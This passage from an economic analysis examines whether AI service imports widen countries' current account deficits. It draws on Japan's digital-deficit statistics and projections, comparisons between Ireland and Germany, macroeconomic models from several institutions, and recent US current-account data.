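|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a paid subscription | 0.1 per cent | $156 million | 2 per cent | $384 million |
| Office workers whose employer buys tokens | 2 per cent | $89 million | 30 per cent | $492 million |
| Price of tokens | One-tenth | $74 million | Five times, as for Fable 5.1 | $780 million |
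| Tokens for each such worker | 1 million a month | $84 million | 100 million a month | $2,460 million |

The size of the bill depends most, by far, on tokens per worker. At 100 million a month, it reaches 0.5 per cent of GDP and 2 per cent of imports, which a finance ministry would notice. That much use would be extraordinary for someone who only asks a chatbot questions, but not for someone who gives long tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. In one biology project that Sacra describes, about 950 of Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. Those tokens would cost $700 at the prices and ratio of input to output assumed here.

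However, high use and high prices are unlikely to go together. If workers used 100 million tokens a month because the price had fallen by 90%, the country's bill would be $300 million instead of $2,460 million. That is still about 50% more than the first estimate, but for 17 times as many tokens.

The estimate also spreads business use evenly over 600,000 workers, but Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from large accounts. If forty companies each spent $2.2 million, the average for Anthropic's larger customers, they would spend $88 million in total, more than all the country's subscribers combined. A statistical office that can fund only one survey would therefore learn more by asking the few hundred largest business buyers what they pay for tokens than by asking households about their subscriptions.

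## Cloud and software imports in Japan and Europe

Japan was buying software and computing from American companies on a large scale well before AI models were for sale. The cost became a public issue under the name "digital deficit" (デジタル赤字), which is a country's payments for digital services from abroad minus its receipts for those it sells abroad. The worry has since spread to AI, and in June 2026 the digital minister warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it did not press ahead with the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026).

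### What Japan counts as digital

The balance of payments has no heading for digital services, so Japanese analysts sort the lines of the services account by whether they relate mainly to goods, people, finance or digital technology. The digital group has five items. Their combined deficit in 2024 was 6.85 trillion yen, or about $42 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate, according to *デジタル経済レポート* ("Digital Economy Report") by Tsuda, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), a team of young officials at Japan's economy ministry. The team leader's slides from July 2025, *デジタル経済レポートから読み解く日本の産業危機からの生き残り戦略* (Tsuda, 2025), show payments of 10.8 trillion yen, receipts of 3.95 trillion and the balance on each item.

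| Item | Deficit in 2024 (trillion yen) | What the payments are for |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and management consulting | 2.5 | Mostly advertising on websites and social media |
| Computer services | 2.5 | Software subscriptions, data processing, commissioned programming |
| Copyright charges | 1.7 | Licences for software and other works |
| Telecommunications and information services | 0.2 | Calls and data, news, search |

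The word "consulting" is misleading, because Japan's Cabinet Office found that payments abroad for internet advertising explain almost the whole deficit on that item. More than a third of the digital deficit therefore comes from Japanese companies buying advertising space from foreign platforms. Some of the payments are not digital. Tsuda and colleagues point out that consulting also covers trade fairs and lawyers' fees, and that computer services include hardware repairs.

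Payments for computer services include AI subscriptions, but also everything from commissioned programming to Netflix and Spotify, which Tsuda (2025) names as typical examples in *デジタル経済レポートの概要と現場に求められるアクション*. The digital deficit is therefore a poor measure of dependence on foreign AI, but its history helps in judging how a country's accounts respond when digital imports grow for a decade.

### A record surplus in the same year

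Japan's digital deficit was 6.7 trillion yen in 2025, slightly smaller than in 2024, according to Kugo (2026), *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, a paper from the Institute for International Monetary Affairs. Consulting accounted for 2.5 trillion yen, copyright charges for 1.8 trillion, and computer, telecommunications and information services together for 2.4 trillion.

Japan's current account surplus in the same year was 32.2 trillion yen, the largest since comparable records began in 1996. Goods trade had a deficit of 0.6 trillion, services a deficit of 3.4 trillion and transfers a deficit of 5.6 trillion. Primary income more than offset these deficits with a surplus of 41.8 trillion, mostly from dividends, interest and profits that Japanese companies and investors earned abroad.

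The services deficit was only half the size of the digital deficit because foreign tourists spend so much in Japan. The trade ministry's 2026 white paper (*経常収支の動向*) reports a record travel surplus of 6.7 trillion yen, which happens to equal the digital deficit. The services deficit was about the same size in 2014 as in 2025. Between those years, according to Suzuki (2026) in *過去最高を記録した経常黒字の実体*, the digital deficit grew from 2.1 trillion to 6.7 trillion yen, while travel and passenger transport went from a deficit of 0.8 trillion to a surplus of 6.2 trillion.

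Digital imports did not cause the tourist boom, so if everything else had stayed the same, a smaller digital deficit would have meant a larger overall surplus. Still, Japan's record shows that a fast-growing digital deficit does not necessarily push a country's current account into deficit. Japan could absorb its digital deficit because it has large foreign assets, which many non-frontier economies lack.

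The record surplus also overstates how much money Japan received. Suzuki calculates that 11.3 trillion yen of it consisted of profits that foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies kept and reinvested abroad. These profits never reached Japan, so they did not help pay for imports such as software subscriptions. Without them, the surplus on the preliminary figures he used was 20.5 trillion yen, which is less than the 23.1 trillion of 2007 but still three times the digital deficit.

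Tsuda and colleagues compare the deficit to a symptom rather than treating it as a problem in itself. In their view, Japanese companies have been left with slow-growing, labour-intensive work while foreign companies hold the profitable markets. According to their figures, foreign companies in 2023 held 98 per cent of the Japanese market for middleware and operating systems (the software on which other programs run), 81 per cent of rented computing infrastructure and 68 per cent of applications. The foreign share was only 21 per cent in the largest market, systems integration (building and maintaining software to a customer's order).

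### The ministry team's projections to 2035

The team built its own model because it distrusted the official figures for this purpose. Companies decide for themselves which heading a payment abroad belongs under, and the central bank combines their answers to protect business secrets, so nobody outside can see which markets produce the deficit. The model starts instead from the sales of 221 companies, sorted into eight markets. For each market,

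payments abroad = companies' sales in Japan × market growth × share sent to headquarters abroad.

Suppose the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign software company sells 100 billion yen of subscriptions, its market grows by 10 per cent and it sends 60 per cent of its sales to headquarters. Its sales are then 110 billion yen, of which 66 billion is paid abroad. The other 44 billion stays in Japan to cover local costs and the profit that tax rules require the subsidiary to keep. Receipts are calculated in the same way from the foreign sales of Japanese companies, and the balance is receipts minus payments.

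The companies' sales are fairly well documented, because the sample covers about 90 per cent of most of the markets. The other two inputs are weaker. The team assumed that each market would keep growing until 2035 at its 2022–24 rate, and it set the share sent abroad for each industry after interviewing experts. According to a note on Tsuda's slides, the "base scenario" uses the highest share defined for each market, so it is less cautious than its name suggests.

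In that scenario, the digital deficit grows by 10.6 per cent a year and reaches 18 trillion yen in 2035. The team then added further losses to produce a pessimistic scenario and a maximum estimate.

| Step | Trillion yen in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Base scenario | 18.0 |
| Foreign companies take a larger share of existing Japanese markets | +5.1 |
| Japanese companies lose market share abroad | +3.3 |
| Foreign companies win most of the new markets for AI | +1.6 |
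| Pessimistic scenario | 28.0 |
| Software inside goods | up to +3.8 |
| Lost sales of Japanese devices | up to +13.5 |
| Maximum | 45.3 |

The report's summary attributes the entire 10 trillion yen gap between the base and pessimistic scenarios to the "AI revolution", but the breakdown on Tsuda's slides assigns only 1.6 trillion yen (about $10 billion) of it to new AI markets. Of that, 0.9 trillion yen is for middleware and operating systems, the category in which Tsuda includes large AI models.

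The largest addition, 5.1 trillion, has a weak connection to AI. The team took the average yearly rise in the foreign share of each market from 2021 to 2023, continued it to 2030 and then held the share constant. Companies had hardly begun to pay for generative AI in those years, so the trend mostly reflects advertising, online platforms and ordinary software. In digital advertising, for example, the foreign share rises from 80 to 95 per cent.

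AI arguably accounts for more than 1.6 trillion. The team expects AI to undermine systems integration, where Japanese companies bill by the hour for work that AI increasingly does, and its pessimistic scenario raises the foreign share of that market from 21 to 32 per cent. AI would then be responsible for some of the larger foreign share at home and some of the receipts lost abroad. The team's model does not separate out this effect, so its figures give only a range for AI's contribution, from 1.6 trillion to 10 trillion.

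### Software hidden in imported goods

The last two additions in the table concern goods. When Japan imports a car, customs officials count its whole price as a goods import, including the cost of the software that runs its screen and driver assistance. The team calls payments for such software a "hidden digital deficit", which excludes general-purpose operating systems such as Windows, Android and iOS because Japan already records their licences under copyright charges.

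For cars, the team multiplied the value of software in vehicles made in Japan by the share that carmakers buy from foreign companies and by the share of that sales revenue that leaves the country. This gave an estimated hidden deficit of up to 1.3 trillion yen in 2035. Adding industrial machinery and communications equipment raises it to 3.8 trillion yen.

Lost sales of Japanese devices are a separate effect. The team expects buyers to increasingly choose cars for their software and to switch from Japanese makes to companies such as Tesla and BYD. It estimates a loss of up to 4.0 trillion yen for the car industry, made up of 2.1 trillion in lost exports and 1.9 trillion in additional imports. Including machinery and communications equipment, the estimated loss is up to 13.5 trillion yen.

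The report's summary gives 1.6 trillion yen for hidden software and 10.3 trillion for lost device sales, but its total of 45.3 trillion adds up only with the larger figures in the body of the report.

The services account leaves out software sold inside goods, including AI such as the image recognition built into a drone. The current account as a whole still includes it, because the price of the drone or the car is already in the goods balance. Moving part of that price to a digital heading would change the composition of the deficit but not its size. The 45.3 trillion yen figure also combines payments for software with a forecast of how many cars Japan will sell, so it is not comparable with the 6.7 trillion yen for 2025.

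### The outcome so far

In the base scenario, the digital deficit was 5.9 trillion yen in 2024 and 6.5 trillion in 2025. The official figures were 6.85 trillion and 6.7 trillion. The levels are close, but the deficit shrank slightly in 2025, whereas the scenario had it growing by a tenth. To reach 18 trillion yen in 2035, the deficit would have to grow by 10.4 per cent a year from its actual 2025 level, and to reach 28 trillion, by 15.4 per cent.

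One flat year does not refute a ten-year projection, but partial data for the first half of 2026 also show no increase in the deficit. The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Balance of Payments Statistics, 1st Half of 2026 C.Y. (Preliminary)* (2026) shows that the deficit on telecommunications, computer and information services fell from 1.25 trillion yen in the first half of 2025 to 1.12 trillion. Payments rose by 4 per cent, to 2.39 trillion, while receipts rose by 20 per cent, to 1.27 trillion. The release does not show consulting and copyright charges separately, so these figures cover only about a third of the digital deficit.

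The reasons receipts are rising matter for the pessimistic scenario, in which Japanese companies grow more slowly abroad than the world market. Receipts on these services reached 2.2 trillion yen in 2025. Kugo attributes that year's increase to the weak yen, which raised the yen value of sales in foreign currency, and to Japanese suppliers meeting growing demand around the world. American cloud companies may also be paying their Japanese subsidiaries more to run data centres in Japan. Compilers record these payments as Japanese exports even when the customers are Japanese. The published totals do not show how much of the growth comes from such payments.

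In advertising, receipts have stayed flat while payments keep growing, which Kugo reads as a sign that Japanese suppliers are not capturing growing demand abroad. Suzuki sees the overall deficit levelling off but thinks its future is unclear. Fees for AI models will add to it, while AI may reduce demand for subscription software, much of which Japan also imports. More data centres in Japan could also move some payments from services to primary income.

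The half-year data also give a rough upper limit on the growth of Japan's AI import bill. Payments under the heading that includes AI rose by 87 billion yen, about $540 million, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic's worldwide revenue grew 13-fold over roughly the same period. Japan's AI imports could have grown by more than $540 million only if payments for other services under the heading fell, or if part of the AI spending appeared elsewhere in the accounts, for example as the profits of a developer's Japanese subsidiary. Because Japan is one of the world's largest economies, the figure supports the view that AI import bills were still modest in early 2026.

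### Ireland, Germany and the United States

Tsuda and colleagues describe the digital deficit as a worldwide phenomenon and report that 40 of 91 countries have one. In his talk, however, Tsuda said that hardly any country apart from Japan has the problem. Both statements are defensible because the result depends heavily on which items count as digital, as the European figures show best.

Tsuda's slides compare countries using data from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. EU countries do not publish a breakdown of their intellectual property charges, so the comparison includes both patent royalties and copyright charges for every country. The figures below are for 2023, in billions of dollars, and cover trade with the whole world.

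| Country | Receipts | Payments | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 355.5 | 181.7 | 173.8 |
| United Kingdom | 180.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Ireland | 267.4 | 213.9 | 53.5 |
| Germany | 137.4 | 133.5 | 3.9 |
| Japan | 71.3 | 76.2 | −4.9 |

On this measure Japan's deficit almost disappears. Japanese manufacturers earn large royalties on their patents, often from their own factories abroad, and these offset most of what the country pays for software and advertising. Germany has a small surplus, but Tsuda says it would have a deficit without patent income, which comes partly from its car industry. He adds that companies such as SAP and Siemens, which sell software and technology around the world, keep Germany's position better than Japan's. Britain's surplus comes more from consulting and financial expertise than from software.

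Ireland, with about five million people, received nearly twice as much as Germany and paid more than the United States did. Tsuda attributes the Irish surplus to low corporate taxes, which attract foreign companies. Billing by American groups' Irish subsidiaries increases Ireland's receipts, and the licence fees they pay their parent companies increase its payments.

The same arrangements decide how large Europe's digital services deficit with the United States appears to be. Suppose a German company pays 100 to the Irish subsidiary of an American software company, and the subsidiary spends 10 on staff and offices in Ireland. If the American parent owns the rights to the software, the subsidiary might pay it 70 for their use, which leaves a profit of 20. If the group has transferred the rights to Ireland, the subsidiary pays nothing for them and its profit is 90. Leaving out Irish tax, the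 accounts look like this:

| Balance | Parent owns the rights | Irish subsidiary owns the rights |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's services trade with Ireland | −100 | −100 |
| EU services trade with the United States | −70 | 0 |
| EU primary income with the United States | −20 | −90 |
| EU current account with the United States | −90 | −90 |

The German customer buys the same product from the same American group in both cases, but the EU's services deficit with the United States is 70 in one and zero in the other, where the money goes to the United States as profit instead. Involving a third country can change the figures again. For example, if a Caribbean subsidiary owns the rights, the EU's deficit is with that territory.

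The UNCTAD comparison cannot be used to calculate Europe's balance with the United States. It covers only three European countries, and their combined balances would include trade with one another as well as with the United States.

European spending on American cloud services and software usually exceeds what Europe pays the United States for them, because the local costs of the suppliers' subsidiaries stay in Europe. The Japanese model adjusts for this explicitly by multiplying sales by the share sent abroad. Without that step, an estimate of spending measures how much European customers depend on American suppliers rather than how much Europe imports.

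Estimates can also differ because they cover different markets. In Japan, rented computing infrastructure was worth about 0.7 trillion yen in 2023, only 2 per cent of the total for the eight digital markets in the study. A figure for "cloud" in this narrow sense will be a small fraction of one that includes office software and business applications. Adding the markets together can count the same money twice, as with Anthropic's sales through Amazon, because software companies pay cloud providers out of their subscription revenue.

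### What carries over to AI

AI imports enter the balance of payments through the same channels as cloud and software imports, often through the same companies' subsidiaries, so they are just as hard to measure. The foreign share of the market is likely to be high at first. For new AI markets, the Japanese team assumed the same foreign shares as in existing software, which is plausible because few companies develop leading models.

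The Japanese model extends three years of sales growth over more than a decade, a strong assumption even for advertising and office software. For AI it would be close to guesswork, because prices fall so fast and use responds so strongly to price. A projection for AI would need separate estimates of price and quantity, which the Japanese model does not have.

Switching AI suppliers is probably easier too, at least for some purchases. Tsuda and colleagues describe how established platforms hold on to customers by bundling services and signing company-wide contracts, which leaves a cheaper rival for any one service little chance. A firm whose own software calls an AI model, as the Chilean engineering firm's tender program does, can test another developer's model on the same documents and change over. It may have to rewrite its instructions, but not move years of records or retrain its staff.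 This advantage weakens when the AI comes inside office software, because the customer then has to leave the whole package to switch.

Open-weight models have no close equivalent in the Japanese data. A Japanese company can download a leading Chinese model and sell its use to local customers, which it cannot do with Netflix or Microsoft's office programs. But if the company runs the model on computers rented from an American cloud provider, much of the spending still goes abroad, to the cloud provider instead of the model's developer. Foreign companies hold 81 per cent of Japan's cloud market. The open model would then reduce the import bill mainly by being cheaper and by leaving the seller's margin in Japan.

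AI can also replace work that software only supports. Foreign software subscriptions often replaced other software, but AI competes with systems integration, a market worth about 13.7 trillion yen in 2023 and served mostly by Japanese companies. If foreign AI replaced 1 trillion yen of this work at a tenth of the price, Japan's imports would rise by only 100 billion yen, while Japanese suppliers would lose 1 trillion yen in sales. Their customers would save the other 900 billion yen and could spend it elsewhere. The digital deficit would barely change, even though the effect on Japanese workers and companies would be greater than that of a much larger rise in payments for advertising.

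The Japanese team recommended using the best foreign services and earning more from abroad with Japanese applications and middleware, rather than trying to replace foreign computing infrastructure soon. The government has since decided to back a Japanese AI model as well. In July 2026 it committed up to 1 trillion yen over five years to a SoftBank-led consortium, partly to rely less on American and Chinese technology (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). That is up to about 200 billion yen a year, compared with the 1.6 trillion that the team's pessimistic scenario adds for new AI markets in 2035. The money will reduce imports only if Japanese customers choose the model over foreign ones that get cheaper every year.

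## Whether a larger AI import bill widens the current account deficit

Japan's record surplus came despite a growing bill for foreign technology, so a larger bill alone doesn't settle what happens to the current account. The argument that AI imports will widen a country's deficit needs four premises:

1. The AI import bill will grow.
2. The AI will not replace other imports.
3. The AI will not raise exports or output enough to pay for itself.
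4. Saving, investment and the exchange rate will not offset the remaining cost.

If all four are true, the deficit widens. If any one of them is wholly false, it does not.

### The bill and the imports it replaces

The premise that the bill will grow is the easiest to defend, since spending on AI has risen even as prices fell. It is less certain that the bill will grow enough to widen the deficit noticeably. The invented middle-income country's bill was only 0.04 per cent of GDP, and it would have to rise to about 25 times that level to add one percentage point of GDP to the deficit by itself. That is possible if companies hand long tasks to agents, but a country's bill could also grow fivefold without any visible effect on its current account.

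Whether AI replaces other imports depends on what buyers give up and where they used to buy it. Suppose the Chilean engineering firm pays $12,000 for AI and drops $30,000 of drafting, translation and software. If 40 per cent of those purchases came from abroad, the firm's other imports fall by $12,000 and its total imports do not change. In general,

change in imports = AI spending − (spending replaced × imported share of that spending).

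The cheaper imported AI is relative to what it replaces, the more likely it is to reduce total imports. If AI costs a tenth of what it replaces, imports fall if more than 10 per cent of the replaced spending went abroad. In Japan, foreign companies supply most software applications, so AI that replaces applications mostly replaces imports.

Much of what AI replaces was never imported. A bank that uses it to answer customers saves on its own staff's wages, and a ministry that uses it to draft letters does not reduce its spending abroad. Companies also tend to add AI before they cancel existing software. A larger AI import bill therefore probably widens the current account deficit in the first few years of adoption, but does so less reliably afterwards, when software contracts come up for renewal.

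### Whether AI pays for itself

Field studies have found that AI raises productivity in particular tasks by 10 to 65 per cent, according to *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026). Estimates for whole economies are much lower. Estimated gains in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, range from 0.07 per cent to about 0.9 percentage points a year.

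Even the lowest of these estimates is large next to the import bill. In the United States, an extra 0.07 per cent a year adds up to about 0.7 per cent of GDP after ten years. A country that gained only half as much would by then be producing 0.35 per cent more each year, almost nine times the 0.04 per cent of GDP that the middle-income country spends on AI. The bill would grow over the decade too, but it is hard to argue that AI will cost importing countries more than it adds to their output.

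Extra output does not necessarily bring extra foreign earnings. A hospital that uses AI to treat more patients earns nothing more from abroad. Higher incomes also draw in imports, since people who earn more buy more foreign cars and phones. AI can therefore add several times its cost to output while the current account deteriorates. The current account can also improve if the gains go to exporters or if residents save most of them. Defenders of the claim that a larger AI import bill widens the deficit do best to concede the output gains and argue about exports. Their argument is stronger still for a country whose service exports AI puts at risk.

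### Saving, investment and the exchange rate

The current account equals saving minus investment, so a larger AI import bill widens the deficit only if residents save less or invest more. Anyone who predicts a wider deficit should explain which of these changes they expect.

A larger AI import bill could plausibly widen the current account deficit in several ways. A company that buys AI may also have to buy servers and reorganise its data, which is investment. A company that gets little from its AI earns lower profits and so saves less. Households may spend more because they expect AI to raise their incomes. If the central bank holds the exchange rate fixed, the currency cannot fall to correct the imbalance.

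Chile's peso floats, so it weakens slightly when importers sell pesos to buy dollars. Chilean exporters then earn more pesos for each dollar of sales, and foreign goods become more expensive in Chile. Both changes narrow the deficit. But a bill of 0.04 per cent of GDP would hardly move the peso, which responds far more to copper prices and interest rates. A country that cannot borrow dollars must cut other imports to pay for the AI.

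Foreign ownership of the importing firm can also offset the effect on the current account. If a foreign-owned copper mine in Chile spends $1 million on American AI and produces no more copper, its profit, which belongs to the foreign parent, falls by $1 million. Chile records $1 million more in service imports and, leaving tax aside, $1 million less in profits due abroad, so its current account does not change.

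The premise about saving, investment and the exchange rate has the least direct evidence of the four. It is also the easiest to leave unstated, because anyone who counts only payments to AI companies has already assumed it.

### One bill, three outcomes

The table shows three ways the current account could be affected if the middle-income country's AI import bill rose by $1 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. Amounts are changes in millions of dollars a year.

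| Change | Worse | Unchanged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI imports | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Foreign software and services that buyers cancel | +100 | +500 | +500 |
| Extra exports | +100 | +400 | +1,200 |
| Other imports that residents buy with extra income | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| Lower profits due to foreign owners | 0 | +200 | 0 |
| Current account | −800 | 0 | +400 |

In the "worse" column, locally owned banks and shops buy AI assistants that add little to sales. Their profits fall by $800 million, which lowers national saving. In the "unchanged" column, buyers cancel more foreign software, and foreign-owned companies bear $200 million of the cost. Residents' income rises by $100 million, and they spend all of it.

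In the "better" column, engineering and software companies use AI to win contracts abroad, and national income rises by $1.2 billion. If households spend $600 million of that and companies invest another $200 million, the current account improves by the remaining $400 million. A finance ministry that saw only the AI bill, the first line of the table, could not tell which column described its country.

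### A model of a country that imports its AI

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) combines such effects in a model of a typical Latin American economy, where firms and households respond to prices. Formal companies make tradable goods using machinery, workers and imported AI, which they buy afresh each quarter. Informal businesses, which employ half the workforce, use only labour and sell only at home. Treating AI as a quarterly purchase fits inference well.

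The country's external debt follows this equation:

debt next quarter = (1 + interest rate) × debt now + AI price × AI quantity − (formal output − formal goods consumed − investment − cost of adjusting the capital stock)

The first term is existing debt plus interest. The AI price times the AI quantity is the AI import bill. The bracket is the surplus of formal output that the country can send abroad after consumption, investment and the adjustment cost. Suppose debt is 100, interest is 2 per cent and the AI bill is 3. If formal output is 60, consumption 40, investment 15 and the adjustment cost zero, the surplus is 5. Debt next quarter is then 102 + 3 − 5 = 100, unchanged. With an AI bill of 4 and the same surplus, debt would rise to 101.

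The interest rate also depends on debt, because lenders charge a country more when it owes more than usual.

How firms respond to cheaper AI depends on how easily it can replace workers, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1.5, firms use 1.5 per cent more AI per worker when its price falls by 1 per cent relative to wages, and AI tends to displace formal staff. At 0.8, they use only 0.8 per cent more, and cheaper AI makes it worthwhile to hire more people to work with it. Montes-Rojas and colleagues ran the model with both values, each time simulating a 1 per cent fall in the world price of AI.

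External debt fell in both cases, about twice as much at 0.8 as at 1.5. Cheaper AI raised formal output, which left more to send abroad. The interest rate fell as debt fell, and companies invested more. Formal employment shrank slightly at 1.5 and grew at 0.8.

### What the result depends on

For the 1.5 setting, Montes-Rojas and colleagues also write that the AI import bill shrinks, because the lower price outweighs the larger quantity. Their own equation for what firms buy points the other way. It can be rearranged as

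AI bill ÷ formal wage bill = constant × (wage ÷ AI price)^(elasticity − 1).

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal labour is 1.5, a 1 per cent fall in the AI price raises the AI bill by about 0.5 per cent relative to formal wages. If it is 0.8, the ratio falls by about 0.2 per cent. Since formal wages rise in the simulation and formal employment barely moves, the bill should grow when the elasticity is 1.5. Debt can fall even if the bill grows, because a country that pays 1 per cent less for what it already buys is better off, and its residents may save part of that gain.

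Households save some of the windfall because the price cut is temporary and they expect AI to become expensive again. The cut shrinks by a tenth each quarter, so about a third of it is gone after one year and nearly nine-tenths after five. If households expected prices to stay low or keep falling, they would have less reason to save, companies would have more reason to invest, and debt might not fall at all.

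The 1 per cent price cut is also tiny. At the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI estimated, prices drop that much in about a day and a half. The solution method uses a linear approximation around the economy's starting point, which suits small changes but is a poor guide to large ones. If wages stayed the same and the price fell 13-fold, the purchasing equation would make the AI bill 3.6 times as large relative to formal wages at an elasticity of 1.5, and 40 per cent smaller at 0.8. Two elasticities that give similar results for a 1 per cent cut would therefore give very different results after a year of price falls at the estimated rate.

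Nobody has measured the elasticity between AI and workers in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues chose their two values from a range that indirect evidence on jobs suggests. Other parameters matter as much for debt:

| Feature of the model | Effect on the debt result |
|---|---|
| AI imports equal about 3 per cent of formal output at an elasticity of 1.5 and 8 per cent at 0.8 | A price cut saves far more than it would in a country that spends 0.04 per cent of GDP |
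| If debt rises from its normal level of 0.10 to 0.11, the quarterly interest rate jumps from 2.0 to 7.6 per cent | Debt can hardly move in either direction |
| Debt changes by no more than about 0.01 per cent of its normal level in an average quarter | The direction means little in practice |

The paper's equations leave even the direction of the effect unclear. In the household budget, the symbol for debt stands for foreign bonds that households own, so a larger AI bill reduces it, but in the debt equation it stands for money owed, so a larger bill increases it. The paper presents one equation as a rewriting of the other, but the two are inconsistent. If the simulation used the household version, the reported fall would mean the country had run down its foreign assets.

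An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to testing the worry about AI import bills. In it, firms shift toward AI while its price stays the same, as they might if rivals were adopting it or managers overrated it. AI imports rise, formal output falls for a time, and external debt grows, slightly more at an elasticity of 1.5 than at 0.8. Montes-Rojas and colleagues therefore warn that the external position could worsen for a while in countries where AI adds little to formal output. The worsening in the model is small, however, and a fall in the price of AI slightly improves an importer's external accounts.

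### Models without an AI bill

Most larger models of AI and the world economy were built to study growth, and few of them include payments for AI services. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), is the most useful for the current account because it includes exchange rates, saving and investment for the whole world. AI enters it as a rise in productivity that costs the user nothing. The size of the rise in each region is

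productivity gain = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark's preparedness × exposure) × access to AI.

Preparedness is an IMF index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect. The United States has preparedness of 0.77 and exposure of 0.67. A region with values of 0.50 and 0.46 and full access to AI would have about 45 per cent of the American productivity gain. In the optimistic scenario, American productivity rises by 4.3 per cent over ten years, so the region's would rise by about 1.9 per cent.

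World GDP is nearly 4 per cent higher after ten years in the optimistic scenario and 1.3 per cent higher in the cautious one. In the optimistic scenario, the United States gains 5.4 per cent, a group of emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa gains 3.2 per cent, and low-income countries gain 2.7 per cent.

The current accounts of advanced economies improve moderately. AI greatly raises productivity in services that countries seldom trade, such as education and health care, which makes them cheaper relative to other goods and services. The real exchange rates of advanced economies then fall, making their exports more competitive. Higher investment lowers their current accounts, but the exchange rate effect is stronger. Because current accounts sum to zero worldwide, those of other regions must weaken by the same total amount.

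The result therefore seems to support the worry about AI imports, but it comes only from differences in productivity and exchange rates, since nobody in the model pays for AI. Cerutti and colleagues also leave out foreign ownership, so an AI developer's local subsidiary has no profits to send home. This omission matters because the market has so few suppliers. If developers can charge well above their costs, part of each payment is profit that goes to the countries where their shareholders live. Adding these profits to the model would probably strengthen the American current account further and weaken those of AI importers.

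The simulations in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) include trade in AI services. According to WITA, a Washington trade association that reposted part of the report, the economists added these services to the WTO's standard trade model, along with lower trade costs and a shift of tasks from workers to AI. In the simulations, world trade in 2040 is 34 to 37 per cent higher than it would be without AI. The WTO attributes the increase to lower trade costs, growth in AI services and productivity gains in industries that trade heavily.

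Those figures cannot show whose deficit grows, because global exports and imports rise together. A country could buy much more AI and also sell much more of something else. Trade models of this kind also commonly fix each country's trade balance by assumption or tie it to a simple saving rule, so they are better suited to studying what countries trade than how much they borrow.

The BIS bulletin has no current account result. In the 70-country simulation that Gambacorta and colleagues report, AI raises American productivity by 0.5 per cent a year for a decade, and GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. The difference is less than 1 point if emerging economies halve their gap in preparedness with the United States. The bulletin's short-run estimates use data for 56 economies and 16 industries from *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced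 and emerging economies*, a BIS working paper. The bulletin's only point about AI imports is that importers of AI-intensive goods and services may gain from lower prices.

| Model | How AI enters | Payments for AI services | Current account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montes-Rojas and colleagues | Input that firms import each quarter | Included | Debt falls slightly when AI gets cheaper, rises when use grows at the same price |
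| Cerutti and colleagues | Free productivity gain | Left out | Improves in advanced economies, so weakens elsewhere in total |
| WTO | Traded service, lower trade costs, productivity gain | Included | Headline results cover trade and income |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Free productivity gain | Left out | No result |

### The American check

The United States sells AI to the rest of the world, but AI also makes it a large importer. About 90 per cent of its high-technology equipment comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a Federal Reserve Board note by Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026). *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that American imports related to AI infrastructure have more than doubled since 2023. A study by Michael Waugh, a Federal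 Reserve economist, estimates the resulting increase in the American trade deficit at $200 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Sales of AI services abroad are far too small to cover that. Even twice Anthropic's estimated $22.6 billion a year from foreign customers would be less than a quarter of it.

The US current account deficit widened from an average of 2.2 per cent of GDP in 2015–19 to an average of about 3.7 per cent since 2023. *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (di Giovanni, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that AI investment had little to do with the increase. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *New York Fed says AI boom has yet to widen US current* (2026).

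| Per cent of GDP | 2015–19 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Private saving | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Government saving | −2.2 | −4.0 |
| Investment | 21.3 | 21.5 |
| Saving minus investment | −2.2 | −4.7 |
| Current account | −2.2 | −3.7 |

The last two rows should be equal, but they differ by a point in the later period because statisticians estimate them from separate data. The table is therefore a better guide to which items moved than to how much they moved. Investment rose by only 0.2 points, while government saving fell by 1.8. Measured from the end of 2019, the gap between saving and investment widened by 2.4 points. Government borrowing accounts for about 1.75 points of that, lower private saving for about half a point, and higher investment for almost none.

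Spending on data centres and computers surged, but other investment weakened. A boom in factory construction faded, companies spent little on other buildings and equipment, and home building has recently declined. Imports followed a similar pattern, with those unrelated to AI 14 per cent below their typical 2023 level in January 2026, according to Fortune. Exports also grew, and TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, finds that the trade deficit has stayed at about $80 billion a month since 2023–24.

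This accounting does not show what would have happened without AI, because the same shares of GDP are consistent with different effects on the deficit. If the data centres pushed up interest rates and the cost of hiring builders, and other companies postponed projects as a result, AI investment replaced other investment and had little effect on the deficit. But if factory construction would have slowed anyway, total investment would have been lower without AI and the deficit smaller, so AI widened it.

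Fiori and colleagues study what usually follows a technology boom. Using quarterly data for 1993–2019, they separate advances that firms can exploit only by installing new equipment from those that raise productivity throughout the economy. After a typical advance that requires new equipment, investment rises by about 2 per cent within a year. The current account deficit, which averages 3 per cent of GDP, widens by about 0.2 percentage points for several quarters and then shrinks again. Fiori and colleagues expect the AI boom to last longer than earlier ones because technology companies keep raising their spending plans.

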